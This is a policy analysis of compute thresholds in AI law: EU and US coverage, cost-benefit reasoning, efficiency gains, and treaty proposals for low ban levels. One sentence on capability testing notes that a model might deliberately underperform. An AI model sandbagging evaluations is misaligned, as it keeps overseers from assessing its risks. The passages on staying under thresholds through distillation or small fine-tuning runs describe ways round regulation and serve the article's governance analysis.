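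### Clues from signatures and summaries

Without an official list, outsiders can look at who signed the Code of Practice. The European Commission says that "most of the relevant providers" have signed. Meta publicly refused in July 2025, although it had trained Llama 3.1 405B with almost four times the threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Any developer of a general-purpose model can sign, so the signatories also include companies with no model close to that threshold.

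Which chapters a company signed can be more informative. In 2025 xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which would have been pointless unless it expected to have a model with systemic risk. A company that signed all three chapters may simply have accepted them as a set, whether or not it expected to have such a model.

The other public record is the summary of training data that every developer of a general-purpose model must publish. The AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin searched for these summaries when enforcement began, and its *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports that they were very hard to find. Researchers found some by accident, and OpenAI's was on a general help page, separate from its model documentation.

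The 39 summaries don't correspond to 39 models. Google had published one document for a whole family of models, while Anthropic and Mistral had published separate ones for models within a family. OpenAI had published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but none for GPT-5.6 Sol. AIAL notes that this could be lawful if Sol is built on Luna and is not different enough to count as a new model. AIAL believes that both models have systemic risk, but bases this on their size and standing, not on a compute figure.

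Summaries are also required for models far below 10^25 FLOP, so a summary doesn't show that a model is above the threshold. Summaries are more useful for confirming that a company regards itself as a provider in the EU. AIAL refers to summaries from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Mistral and xAI, and Epoch AI's data lists all five as developers of models above 10^25 FLOP. Five is therefore a reasonable minimum for the number of providers in the EU, counting every company that has ever crossed the threshold. Adding Meta and Nvidia gives seven again. No similar method works for counting models, because the summaries group them inconsistently and the newest models have no public compute estimates.

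### Why the public count and the EU's coverage differ

The largest difference arises because the Act gives extra time, until August 2027, to models that were on the EU market before August 2, 2025. The law firm Wilson Sonsini, in its WSGR Data Advisor, advises companies to document which of their models qualify. Of the 36 known models above 10^25 FLOP, developers had announced 34 before the 2025 date. The other two are OpenAI's GPT-5, released five days after that date, and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, from September 2025.

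By contrast, all 18 of the main American releases from July 2025 to June 2026 that lack a compute estimate came after the date. Some may be updates of older models and so keep the later deadline. Even so, the public cannot estimate the compute of most models that the AI Office can already police. The office must wait until 2027 to police most of the models that do have public estimates.

Other models are missing because of where their developers are based. Even a free download can count as supply in the EU if it is part of a commercial activity, yet AIAL found a summary from only one Chinese developer, MiniMax, and none from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent, Xiaomi or Huawei. Open weights do not explain this, because the Act exempts many open models from some documentation but not from the summary. Some of the Chinese models may have been on the market before August 2025, or another company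 may have become the provider by building them into a product. Otherwise, their developers are breaking the rule. The missing models probably affect the systemic-risk count less than the list of names suggests, because the strongest Chinese open models with compute estimates are just below 10^25 FLOP.

The Act can also cover models that no tracker includes. According to the European Commission's 2024 answers, the Act's exception for models used only in a company's internal processes does not apply to models with systemic risk.

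A developer may notify late or not at all. The Commission can still designate the model, but the company usually holds the evidence. The AI Office has opened a confidential whistleblower tool that employees could use to report an unnotified model. A scientific panel of 60 experts can also send the Commission formal alerts, but it had only recently held its first meeting when enforcement began in August 2026.

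Nobody outside the Commission can tell how often developers fail to notify it of a model. AIAL judged that 20 models lacked a summary that was already due, so developers do not meet every duty on time. Notifications may be more reliable, because a developer that hides a leading model from the AI Office risks a fine over a product the office is certain to notice.

### Zero to 15 companies in the United States

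The only official estimate of how many companies a threshold of 10^26 would cover comes from a rule that never took effect. The Commerce Department proposed the rule in September 2024 under President Biden's executive order, and it would have required regular reporting. In the Federal Register (2024), the US government's official journal, the department estimated that "between zero and 15 companies" exceeded the thresholds for models and computing clusters.

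The range is wide, given that the department had already sent a mandatory questionnaire in January 2024 to companies it believed were developing or planning such models. But the department made the estimate only to show that the rule would not burden small businesses, so it needed to establish only that every company affected was large and well funded. It expected the companies and others covered to spend a total of 5,000 hours a year on reporting, or about 330 hours each if there were 15.

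The notice described the 10^26 threshold as above "all or virtually all models in use", so the number of models covered could realistically have been zero. It cited the list that Rahman and colleagues had compiled for Epoch AI, which means the government was relying partly on a public tracker that others also used.

The upper end probably reflects the cluster test and companies' plans. Companies had to report a cluster if its chips could together perform more than 10^20 operations a second and had fast enough connections. About 100,000 H100s can reach that speed, and at 40 percent of it they would complete a training run of 10^26 operations in 29 days. A company could therefore have had to report because of its hardware before training any model of that size. The rule also covered training runs planned for the following six months and required a new notification every quarter.

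President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the department had finished the rule. Grok-3 and GPT-4.5 came out within the next six weeks, so xAI and OpenAI must have been training or preparing them while the order was still in force. xAI and OpenAI remain the only companies with a model publicly estimated to be above 10^26 FLOP. Other companies have very likely trained one too, but it would take at least 14 more to bring the total above 15.

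The Federal Register notice also predicted that the number of companies would grow, and noted that the department could limit the growth by updating the thresholds. The number of models above 10^26 has so far grown more slowly than outside forecasters expected. The known number above 10^25 has risen by more than half since the Commission wrote of a handful of companies.

### The $500 million test in the states

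Lawmakers in California and Illinois do not seem to have estimated how many companies their laws would cover. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, described the aim of the RAISE Act only in general terms, saying that it would hold "the biggest developers accountable" (quoted by the law firm Davis Polk, 2026).

All three states define the biggest developers by revenue as well as compute. In New York, a company that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish a report on the model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. It must register and publish a safety framework only if it and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026), which draws on the statute. By the same account, the fines apply only to companies above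 both thresholds, so a company below the revenue line can't be fined under the act for failing to report.

If such a test had applied to the 13 developers when each first crossed 10^25 FLOP, it would have excluded six young companies whose own sales in the previous year were almost certainly below $500 million: OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection, Mistral, Zhipu and xAI. The other seven (Google, Meta, Nvidia, Alibaba, ByteDance, Huawei and Aramco) were, or belonged to, established businesses with far more revenue than that. OpenAI had barely begun to sell anything in 2022, so the test would have left it out when it released GPT-4, then the most capable model in the world, in March 2023.

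xAI is a less certain case, because the law might have treated Elon Musk's other companies as affiliates and counted their revenue too. Without them, the test would have cut the number of companies with the heaviest duties from 13 to seven.

The effect today is much smaller. OpenAI is now far above $500 million, and so is xAI if its affiliates count. The test would matter more for a new, well-funded company with no product. At 2024 chip rental prices, a training run of 10^26 FLOP would cost $125 million, so a start-up that had raised $2 billion could pay for 16 such runs before it sold anything.

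New York's original law would have treated such a company differently. It used the cost of compute to decide which developers to cover, but the legislature later replaced this test with the revenue requirement, according to National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026). A spending test covers a company that trains an expensive model before it has found customers, while a revenue test does not. The advantage of a revenue test is that a company with $500 million in sales can afford compliance staff.

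### New York's register

On November 10, 2026, New York opened an online portal where large frontier developers must register by January 1, 2027. The portal is behind a login, and Bot Mutiny found that neither the law nor the state's announcement named any company. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) names OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies that must register, but this is the outlet's interpretation and doesn't come from a public register.

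OpenAI and Anthropic probably both qualify as frontier developers. OpenAI does if the public estimate of GPT-4.5's training compute is correct. Anthropic's case is less clear, because its co-founder said that most of the Claude models released in 2026 had used less than 10^26 FLOP. But a company needs only one model above 10^26 FLOP to qualify, so Anthropic could be on the register even if nearly all its models are below the threshold. The number of registered companies will therefore be a poor guide to the number of frontier models, even if the state publishes it.

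The incident reports won't help much either. They are exempt from New York's freedom of information law, and the annual summaries that begin in 2028 will contain only anonymous, combined information. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the think tank American Enterprise Institute, defends mandatory transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. So far, that transparency extends to how developers manage risk, but not to which developers the laws cover.

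Counting published safety frameworks is a better way to estimate the number of companies, because every large frontier developer has to publish one. Companies can also publish frameworks voluntarily, so the total is an upper limit on the number of large frontier developers that are complying.

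## Weighing models wrongly caught against models missed

The best level for a threshold depends on how likely models are to be dangerous at each level of training compute, and on how much worse it is to miss a dangerous model than to check a harmless one. The number of models above a threshold is therefore not enough to judge whether it is at the right level. For example, a threshold that covers 36 models is badly placed if nearly all of them are harmless, or if several dangerous models used less compute.

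### Why every simple rule makes both errors

Lawmakers set a minimum driving age of sixteen to keep irresponsible drivers off the road, knowing that it will exclude some careful fifteen-year-olds and admit some reckless adults. Schauer (1991), in *Rules and the Rule of Law*, uses this example to explain that a rule is a generalisation that officials follow even when it fails to serve its purpose. Officials could instead judge each case on its merits and treat the number as a rule of thumb.

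Schauer sees these as two ends of a continuum. The American state laws are close to the rule end, because a general model either exceeds 10^26 operations or does not. The EU's AI Act is nearer the middle, because a developer can contest the presumption of systemic risk and the Commission can designate a model below 10^25 FLOP. Officials usually seem to claim less power when they narrow a rule than when they widen it. In Schauer's example, letting a guide dog into a restaurant that bans dogs is less contentious than using the ban to keep out a pig. The AI Act partly reverses this, because it explicitly lets the Commission widen the rule and sets a demanding standard for exceptions.

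*The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules* (Diver, 1983) compares three ways to write a rule for retiring airline pilots. The aim is to retire a pilot when the expected cost of accidents exceeds the cost of finding and training a replacement. Mandatory retirement at sixty is clear, but it grounds many fit pilots and may let some unfit ones fly. A ban on pilots who pose an "unreasonable risk" fits the aim better, but people will disagree about what it means. Detailed tables of age, eyesight, blood pressure and flying hours could be clear and accurate, but they would be hard to use.

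The AI Act contains a version of each. Its 10^25 threshold works like the sixtieth birthday, and its definition of high-impact capabilities works like the ban on unreasonable risk. The annex that guides designation lists criteria such as parameters, data and number of users, but doesn't weight them. Diver thought such lists add little clarity.

In *An Economic Analysis of Legal Rulemaking*, Ehrlich and Posner (1974) weigh the costs and benefits of making legal rules precise. Diver likewise recommends the wording with the greatest net benefit to society. For a compute threshold, that means estimating the harm from wrongly catching a model and the harm from missing one.

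| | Dangerous model | Harmless model |
|---|---|---|
| **Above the threshold** | Correctly caught | Over-inclusion: a needless check, at cost F |
| **Below the threshold** | Under-inclusion: a missed danger, at cost M | Correctly left alone |

### What could stand in for "dangerous"

Nobody can fill in this table by looking at the models alone, because danger also depends on a model's surroundings. Heim and Koessler note, for example, that it matters whether AI helps attackers more than defenders. A model could become much less dangerous after software companies fix the flaws it can find.

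Estimating risk directly would be ideal, but there is little historical data and an enormous number of scenarios to consider. Tests of dangerous capabilities are more practical. They can show that a model has an ability but can hardly prove that it lacks one, because small changes in a question's wording can change the result. Developers could also choose favourable tests, and a model might deliberately underperform.

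Another possible stand-in is effective compute, which adjusts training compute for better methods. A model has four times the effective compute of GPT-4 if GPT-4's methods would have needed four times GPT-4's compute to match the model's performance. Heim and Koessler advise regulators against using effective compute for now, because researchers disagree about which performance measure to use and when to apply it.

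The AI Act compares a model with the most advanced ones, so an unchanged model can stop qualifying when better models appear. This can't happen under a definition based on a fixed ability, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon. Two people using different definitions can therefore agree on every fact about an old model and still disagree about whether catching it is an error.

### When a check is worth its cost

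Let p be the probability that a model is dangerous. Leaving the model alone has an expected cost of pM, and checking it has an expected cost of (1 − p)F. Checking is the better choice when

(1 − p)F < pM, or equivalently p > F / (F + M)

If missing a dangerous model is ten times as bad as checking a safe one, a regulator should check any model with more than a 9.1 percent chance of being dangerous. The cut-off falls to about 1 percent if a miss is 100 times as bad, and to about 0.1 percent if it is 1,000 times as bad.

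The formula assumes that a check always prevents the harm. If a check works only half the time, M should be halved, which roughly doubles the cut-off when a miss is much worse than a check.

A model that passes a test may still need further checks. Suppose a model has a 5 percent chance of being dangerous, and a test detects 80 percent of dangerous models and never flags a harmless one. If the model passes, it still has about a 1 percent chance of being dangerous. That is low enough to stop checking if missing a dangerous model is ten times as bad as doing another check, but ten times too high if it is 1,000 times as bad.

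The cut-off also depends on what the law requires. The reporting rule that the US Commerce Department proposed in 2024 would have taken each company perhaps 330 hours a year, or about $50,000 at an assumed $150 an hour. If missing a dangerous model would cost $1 billion, reporting is worthwhile for a model with at least a 1 in 20,000 chance of being dangerous. A $5 million evaluation would be worthwhile only if that chance were above about 1 in 200. The real difference is smaller, because a report prevents less harm than a thorough evaluation.

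Heim and Koessler reach the same conclusion without the formula. They argue that a crude measure such as compute should trigger only cheap, provisional duties, and that stricter duties call for a higher threshold. Some critics agree about the cheap duties. *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, from the newsletter Hyperdimensional, calls a threshold acceptable for getting a few large companies to tell the government their plans, but probably ineffective for rules that impose real costs.

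### A worked example

Consider an invented population of 250 models, six of them dangerous.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Models | Dangerous | Share dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 to 10^25 | 200 | 1 | 0.5% |
| 10^25 to 10^26 | 40 | 2 | 5% |
| Above 10^26 | 10 | 3 | 30% |

The next table gives the total cost of errors at three possible thresholds. The cheapest option in each cost column is in bold.

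| Threshold | Harmless models caught | Dangerous models missed | Cost if M = 10F | Cost if M = 100F | Cost if M = 1,000F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 244 | 0 | 244F | 244F | **244F** |
| 10^25 | 45 | 1 | 55F | **145F** | 1,045F |
| 10^26 | 7 | 3 | **37F** | 307F | 3,007F |

If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a needless check rather than 10 times, the best threshold is 100 times lower. Lowering it from 10^26 to 10^25 adds 38 needless checks and prevents two misses, so it is worthwhile if a miss is more than 19 times as bad as a needless check. Lowering it again to 10^24 adds 199 needless checks and prevents one miss, so it is worthwhile only if a miss is more than 199 times as bad. People who agree completely about the models can therefore want very different thresholds because they disagree about how bad a miss is compared with a needless check.

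The conclusion at the lowest level depends on the share of the smallest models that are dangerous, which nobody can measure well. If that share were 0.1 percent instead of 0.5 percent, the ratio needed to justify a threshold of 10^24 would rise from 199 to about 1,000. Even if a regulator thoroughly examined 200 such models and found none dangerous, the true share could be as high as 1.5 percent at the 95 percent confidence level.

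The example also assumes that a regulator can check every model properly, but Erben and colleagues warn that a shortage of staff and expertise limits how many models an authority can assess. Suppose the regulator can do 50 thorough checks, exactly enough for a threshold of 10^25. If it spread the same effort over all 250 models above 10^24 and each check became a fifth as effective, it would miss 4.8 dangerous models on average instead of one. Under these assumptions, 10^25 is the better threshold even if one miss counts as much as 1,000 checks.

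### Why harmless models get caught

Age is the most obvious reason a threshold catches models it shouldn't. By the end of 2024, developers had announced 23 of the 36 models publicly known to have used more than 10^25 FLOP. Few of these are still close to the best models, so most are wrongly included by the AI Act's relative standard. The case for excluding them is weaker on a fixed standard, because an old model keeps whatever dangerous abilities it had. Erben and colleagues argue that its risk can still fall as society builds defences, with help from newer models, but this happens only if people build those defences.

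Thresholds can also wrongly catch models with a narrow purpose. The laws exclude many of these by covering only general models, although it is unclear whether video generators count as general. Some general models also need extra compute for harmless reasons. Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, notes that a model serving many languages needs more compute to perform as well in each language as a model trained on that language alone. A threshold could therefore penalise developers for serving more of the world's population.

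President Biden's executive order set a separate threshold of 10^23 operations for biological models, which led to both errors. xTrimoPGLM, a protein model, used about six times that much compute, but Hooker found no sign that it posed a distinctly greater risk than earlier models. Galactica-120B could work with biological sequences but probably escaped the threshold because they were not the main part of its training data. A developer could have avoided the lower threshold by keeping biological data below half of the total.

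A developer can also use compute badly. Hooker gives the example of Falcon 180B, which performed worse than Meta's Llama 3 8B despite having more than 20 times as many parameters. The parameter counts overstate the difference in compute, because developers train small models on far more data than they used to. Training Llama 3 8B took about 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP, as much as training a model of Falcon's size on 670 billion tokens.

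OpenAI's models are a better example because the estimates are of compute. GPT-5 was more capable than GPT-4.5 but used about a sixth of the compute. A threshold of 10^26 FLOP catches the weaker model and misses the stronger one, though this does not prove that GPT-4.5 is harmless or GPT-5 dangerous.

### Why dangerous models get missed

Developers can train capable models with less compute by removing duplicate and low-quality text from their training data, or by finding better designs and training methods. Hooker tracked the best models with at most 13 billion parameters on a public leaderboard and found that their average score rose from about 39 to 77 percent in two years. Some of that gain may reflect tuning to the leaderboard's tests. The evidence from 2026 is more direct. According to Anthropic, some Claude models that advanced the frontier used less than 10^26 FLOP.

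**Distillation.** Suppose a developer has a teacher model with 100 billion active parameters, trained with 10^26 FLOP. Generating a trillion tokens of training material takes about two operations per parameter for each token, or 2 × 10^23 FLOP. Training a student with 10 billion parameters on that material takes another 6 × 10^22. Even if the compute used to generate the material counts toward the student's total, that total is 2.6 × 10^23 FLOP, under 3 percent of the EU threshold. How much dangerous ability passes to the student depends on the material and the task, so a low total does not show whether the student is dangerous.

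Reinforcement learning and fine-tuning count toward the legal totals, but they can add more ability than their share of compute suggests. Erben and colleagues examined a technique that trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. Applying it to Tülu 405B, a version of Llama 3.1 405B, took about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, roughly a hundred-thousandth of the compute used to train the original model. In the results they cite, average scores rose only slightly, from 58.2 to 61.2. But they warn that such methods can greatly improve particular abilities, which an average would hide. A developer whose model is just below a threshold could improve it this way many times without crossing the threshold.

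A model can use more computation when it is run, by trying a problem repeatedly, reasoning at length or looking up information. If it succeeds 2 percent of the time and the user can recognise a correct answer, the chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.98^100, or 87 percent. For a model with 17 billion active parameters that writes 10,000 tokens per attempt, the 100 attempts take about 3.4 × 10^16 FLOP, which is a few billionths of the EU threshold and does not count as training compute.

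Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, compared the AI Act, the revoked American order and British proposals, and found that none imposes duties based on the computation a model uses when it runs. In Ansari's illustration, extra computation at that stage lets a model trained with 10^24 FLOP match one trained with 10^26. That hundredfold difference is hypothetical and well above the 5- to 20-fold gain cited both by Hooker and by Heim and Koessler for improvements made after the main training run.

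Access to information can matter as much as extra reasoning. Hooker notes that some models can read whole books at once, so a user could supply sensitive biological data that was never in the training set. Companies also combine several models and tools into one product. Hooker argues that risk depends on the whole system, while Erben and colleagues think that a group of models answering together is unlikely to have dangerous abilities that none of its members has. Their argument covers groups that choose among the members' answers, so it applies less well to agents that use tools and divide up long tasks.

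### Hooker's criticism and the reply

Hooker concluded in July 2024 that compute thresholds were "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk", partly on the grounds that nobody had justified the chosen numbers. Scaling laws predict a model's loss, but a regulator needs to know when a dangerous ability will appear. Progress in writing code has been fairly predictable across ten orders of magnitude of compute, but many other abilities improve erratically, and researchers often fit scaling laws to fewer than 100 models.

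Hooker also objected that thresholds direct attention to future dangers and away from present ones. Larger models tend to produce more toxic text and to reveal more private information from their training data, but these problems also occur in models trained with far less than 10^25 FLOP. Hooker preferred to judge models by several measures, including compute. *The Limits of Thresholds*, a policy paper from Cohere, the AI company whose research lab Hooker then led, made a similar case to governments.

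Heim and Koessler replied that the essay identified real problems but misjudged what thresholds are for. They agreed that compute is a very crude measure of risk, but saw it only as a way to select models for closer examination. Bias, privacy and copyright need rules that apply to all models or to particular uses, so leaving them out is not a flaw in a compute threshold. They also expected the link between compute and risk to weaken gradually, and doubted that improvements after the main training run would let a model catch up with one trained with orders of magnitude more compute.

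The two sides disagree more about the alternatives than about the facts. Hooker objects to using compute as the main test of risk, while Heim and Koessler defend it as the first of several tests. The practical question is whether compute, as a first test, misses too many dangerous models, because a model it misses may never be tested further.

Evidence from 2025 and 2026 supports Hooker on this point. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, written when GPT-4 was current, defended thresholds because the frontier language models had consistently been those trained with the most compute. GPT-5 and the 2026 Claude models broke that pattern. Erben and colleagues raised a similar concern in 2025, that compute thresholds would stop working as an early warning if developers kept improving existing models with little extra compute instead of training larger ones. They saw no sign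 of this at the time. The Claude figures are at least a partial sign, although they do not show how many of those models shared a pre-training run.

Two of Hooker's other criticisms now apply less. Hooker complained that no law explained how to count operations for models with several expert components or for merged models, but the Commission's 2025 guidelines now cover much of this. Hooker also feared that thresholds would become "decorative" because they covered almost no models. That no longer describes the EU's threshold, though it is closer to true of the 10^26 threshold, which only three models are publicly known to have crossed.

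Heim and Koessler's suggested tenfold safety margin would also have worked in one important case. With that margin, a regulator in 2024 worried about abilities expected at 10^26 FLOP would have set the threshold at 10^25. GPT-5, at 6.6 × 10^25, would have been above it.

### How misses grow with time

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes algorithmic progress as the most widely discussed structural threat to compute-based rules. Suppose that better methods divide the compute needed for a given ability by g each year. An ability that once took C₀ FLOP then takes, after t years,

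C = C₀ / g^t

The value of g is uncertain, so this section assumes a range of 1.8 to 5.3. An ability that took 10^25 FLOP in December 2023, when EU negotiators agreed on their threshold, would take 10^25 / 1.8^3, or 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP, three years later at the slower rate. At the faster rate, it would take 10^25 / 5.3^3, or about 7 × 10^22 FLOP. A 90-day run that needed about 3,200 H100 chips in 2023 would now need about 550 at the slower rate and 22 at the faster one.

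| Compute needed with December 2023 methods | Needed in December 2026 if g = 1.8 | Needed in December 2026 if g = 5.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 1.7 × 10^24 | 7 × 10^22 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 1.7 × 10^25 | 7 × 10^23 |
| 10^27 FLOP | 1.7 × 10^26 | 7 × 10^24 |

An ability that needed 10^27 FLOP in 2023 would still require more compute than both the European and the American thresholds at the slower rate, but less than both at the faster rate. The uncertainty about g therefore matters more than the tenfold difference between the two laws' thresholds.

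One recent comparison suggests an even faster rate. DeepSeek-V4-Pro matched GPT-5's overall capability score about eight months later with roughly a seventh of the estimated compute, which would mean that the compute needed for a given score falls more than tenfold a year. This probably overstates the average rate because it comes from a single striking pair, and the estimate of GPT-5's compute is speculative.

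In the invented population, a tenfold gain in efficiency would give each group of models the share of dangerous ones that the group above it had before. That gain would take 1.4 years at the faster rate and 3.9 years at the slower. Afterward, a threshold kept at 10^26 would miss 22 dangerous models instead of three. If missing a dangerous model is ten times as bad as checking a safe one, the best threshold would fall from 10^26 to 10^25, because models between those levels would have a 30 percent chance of being dangerous.

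Heim and Koessler regard the rate of efficiency gains as an upper limit on how quickly a threshold might need to fall. An ability usually appears first in a leading company's model, and others reproduce it later with less compute. If the first model used 10^26 FLOP, governments and companies would have 1.4 to 3.9 years to study the danger and prepare for it before a model below the EU's threshold of 10^25 had the same ability. That period is shorter if the leading company trains its model efficiently. An ability that first appears in a model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP could be available below the EU's threshold within 5 to 14 months.

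## The case for thresholds far below 10^25 FLOP

Some researchers think governments should already be stopping training runs far smaller than those current laws cover. The most detailed case comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes catastrophe as the most likely outcome if anyone builds a superhuman AI with current methods. MIRI's researchers want to prohibit new training runs above 10^24 FLOP. That is a tenth of the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk and a hundredth of the level in the American state laws.

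### A ban at 10^24 and monitoring from 10^22

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. The paper defines artificial superintelligence as AI capable enough to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The treaty would stop anyone from building it until researchers know how to do so safely, which could take decades.

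| Training compute | Rule in the draft | Rough cost | Time on 16 H100 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^22 FLOP | Inspectors must approve and may monitor the run | $10,000 | 7 days |
| Above 10^23 FLOP | Ban on further training of an existing model | $100,000 | 73 days |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Ban on all training | $1 million | 2 years |

The costs are scaled from MIRI's figure of about a million dollars for 10^24 FLOP. The times assume 8-bit arithmetic at 50 percent of top speed, as Scher and colleagues do.

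Monitoring in this draft requires approval as well as reporting. Before a run above 10^22 FLOP starts, the country hosting it must report the expected compute and give the treaty's technical body access to all the training code and data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run in writing, after checking that it uses only techniques on an approved list. The technical body can pause a run if the model shows worrying abilities. It can also exempt work it considers safe, such as medical technology or self-driving vehicles, even above 10^24 FLOP.

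Each level has its own justification. Scher and colleagues set the ban below the level at which they expect danger with 2025 algorithms, and slightly below near-frontier models such as DeepSeek-V3, to leave a margin for better methods. Models trained with 10^22 FLOP have so far seemed innocuous, and hobbyists are unlikely to reach that level by accident. The limit on further training addresses existing models. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP and had published the parameters of many of them. A treaty could not stop people from using those models, but it could prevent large improvements to them.

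The treaty would allow clusters of up to 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, to stay outside monitored data centres. The owner of such a cluster would need two years to break the ban on new models but only about ten weeks to break the limit on further training. The exemption therefore weakens the treaty's control over existing models more than its control over new ones.

### Advocates differ by a factor of a thousand

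Andrea Miotti, then at the AI company Conjecture, had proposed a ban at the same level two years earlier. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) set a "Moratorium Threshold" of 10^24 FLOP and a "Danger Threshold" of 10^21 FLOP, above which developers would have to follow safety rules. Miotti and Wasil (2023) also argued for a global cap in *Taking control*, on behalf of the campaign group ControlAI.

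*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, lists Miotti's treaty at 10^21 FLOP. That is the level at which the treaty's regulation starts, and it is easy to confuse with the level of its ban, 10^24. The review gives 10^23 for a proposal by Bilge, 10^24 for one by Trager and others, and 10^25 for the campaign group PauseAI, which also uses a test based on the number of parameters.

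*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, July 2026) compares eight proposals for international control of AI. Four concentrate on verification and do not specify a threshold. The table gives the other four, with Miotti's 2023 treaty for comparison.

| Proposal | Regulate or monitor from | Prohibit from |
|---|---|---|
| Miotti, 2023 | 10^21 | 10^24 |
| Scher and colleagues, 2025 | 10^22 | 10^24 |
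| Al Ramiah and colleagues, 2025 | None given | 10^25 |
| Miotti and others, 2025 | 10^25 | 10^27 |
| Anthony Aguirre, 2025 | 10^25 | 10^27 |

The entry for Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) is less certain than the rest. Their paper, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, describes a system for halting large training runs, but its discussion of thresholds mentions 10^25 only as a figure that regulatory proposals often cite and as a trigger for closer scrutiny. Koopmanschap also worked on the later paper that classifies the threshold as a ban, so that classification probably matches the original intent.

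Fear of extinction does not by itself lead people to propose a low threshold. Miotti's 2023 treaty set its ban at 10^24 FLOP, and both of its thresholds were expected to fall as methods improved. The 2025 plan, *A Narrow Path*, also aims to prevent human extinction, but it sets its ban a thousand times higher, at 10^27 FLOP. That would leave every publicly known model legal, since the largest known training run used about 5 × 10^26. A ban at 10^24 would prohibit anyone from repeating most of the leading runs since GPT-4. Two of the four recent proposals would also start regulating at 10^25, where the EU's systemic-risk duties start now.

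### Nobody knows where the danger starts

MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* starts from the premise that nobody knows how much compute it would take to train a superintelligence, or an AI that could do AI research by itself. Scaling laws cannot be used to determine this amount, partly because they assume that algorithms and data stay the same, while both are improving quickly.

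MIRI's researchers want to keep new models well below the frontier, even though in November 2025 they believed that frontier models were not yet dangerous in the relevant sense. They compare the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right decision is to brake hard. They describe their threshold of 10^24 FLOP as a best guess, and admit that by adopting it "we would be taking a gamble" that it is low enough.

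One can reply that this reasoning supports a safety margin but doesn't establish its size, since it fits 10^23 or 10^25 about as well as 10^24. Dozens of models had also passed 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, and MIRI did not consider even the largest of them dangerous in its sense, which is some evidence against danger at that level. That record would reassure someone worried about ordinary accidents, but not someone who thinks a single failure could kill everyone.

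There is some precedent for setting a ceiling below what already exists. Scher and colleagues point to the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which made the naval powers scrap dozens of large warships. The comparison is imperfect, because the navies knew what a battleship could do and could count the ones they were giving up.

### Efficiency gains

Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, though MIRI thought that recent progress had been much faster. MIRI imagined the treaty taking effect one to two years after November 2025. Even at the threefold rate, a developer with 10^24 FLOP in late 2027 could match what took 9 × 10^24 FLOP in late 2025. The proposed ban at 10^24 FLOP would then be roughly as strict, in terms of capability, as a ban at 10^25 FLOP would have been when the draft came out.

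Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to almost two years of average progress. A regulator would have little warning of another such jump, and a low threshold would leave more margin for one.

However, a lower threshold only delays the problem. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, lowering a threshold tenfold delays it by about 2.1 years but brings all the extra models under the rule immediately. After 4.2 years, a run of 10^22 FLOP could do what took 10^24 at the start, and the ban's threshold would be a hundred times too high. A single H100 could match the original 16-chip limit after two and a half years.

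Scher and colleagues accept this, so their treaty also bans research into more efficient training methods and better AI chips. They call such restrictions "normally a bad idea" but see no alternative, since progress would otherwise make ordinary computers dangerous. The 10^24 threshold therefore depends on the rest of the treaty. A country that adopted it in national law without the research ban would take on most of the burden of a low threshold and get only a few years of protection.

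### Cheap improvements to existing models

A developer can make a finished model much more capable with much less compute than its original training used. For example, DeepSeek turned V3 into R1 with an estimated 8 × 10^23 FLOP of further training. The treaty's limit of 10^23 FLOP on further training would have prohibited R1 even if V3 had been legal.

That limit would also apply to a lot of harmless work. Thomson Reuters estimates that it used more than four times that much compute to adapt Alibaba's Qwen3.5 into an assistant for lawyers and accountants, so it would have needed an exemption.

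Some improvements use too little compute for any practical threshold to catch. Training Tülu 405B on pairs of better and worse answers took about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, which is 200 times below the limit on further training and 20 times below the level at which monitoring starts. A lower threshold would still catch large reasoning upgrades like R1's.

The draft's definitions also leave open whether inspectors should add up successive runs on the same model. If they did not, a developer could reach 9 × 10^23 FLOP in ten legal runs of 9 × 10^22 each. Every run would still need approval, so the inspectors could refuse the later ones, but the limit on the model's total compute would then depend on their judgement rather than a fixed number.

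### Scrutiny before training ends

MIRI would prefer to limit capabilities directly, but a model may be impossible to contain by the time training reveals its capabilities. Scher and colleagues add that if a dangerous model exists, governments have to control how people run it as well as how they train new ones, and that requires much more intrusive monitoring.

The need for early scrutiny is a good reason to require notice before training starts, but it only weakly supports a low threshold. A run planned for 10^26 FLOP passes 10^24 when it is 1 percent complete, but a law with a threshold of 10^26 can require a report before the run reaches either point. The EU and the American states already apply their rules to developers before training ends. Early scrutiny justifies a lower threshold only for runs that stay small but turn out to be dangerous.

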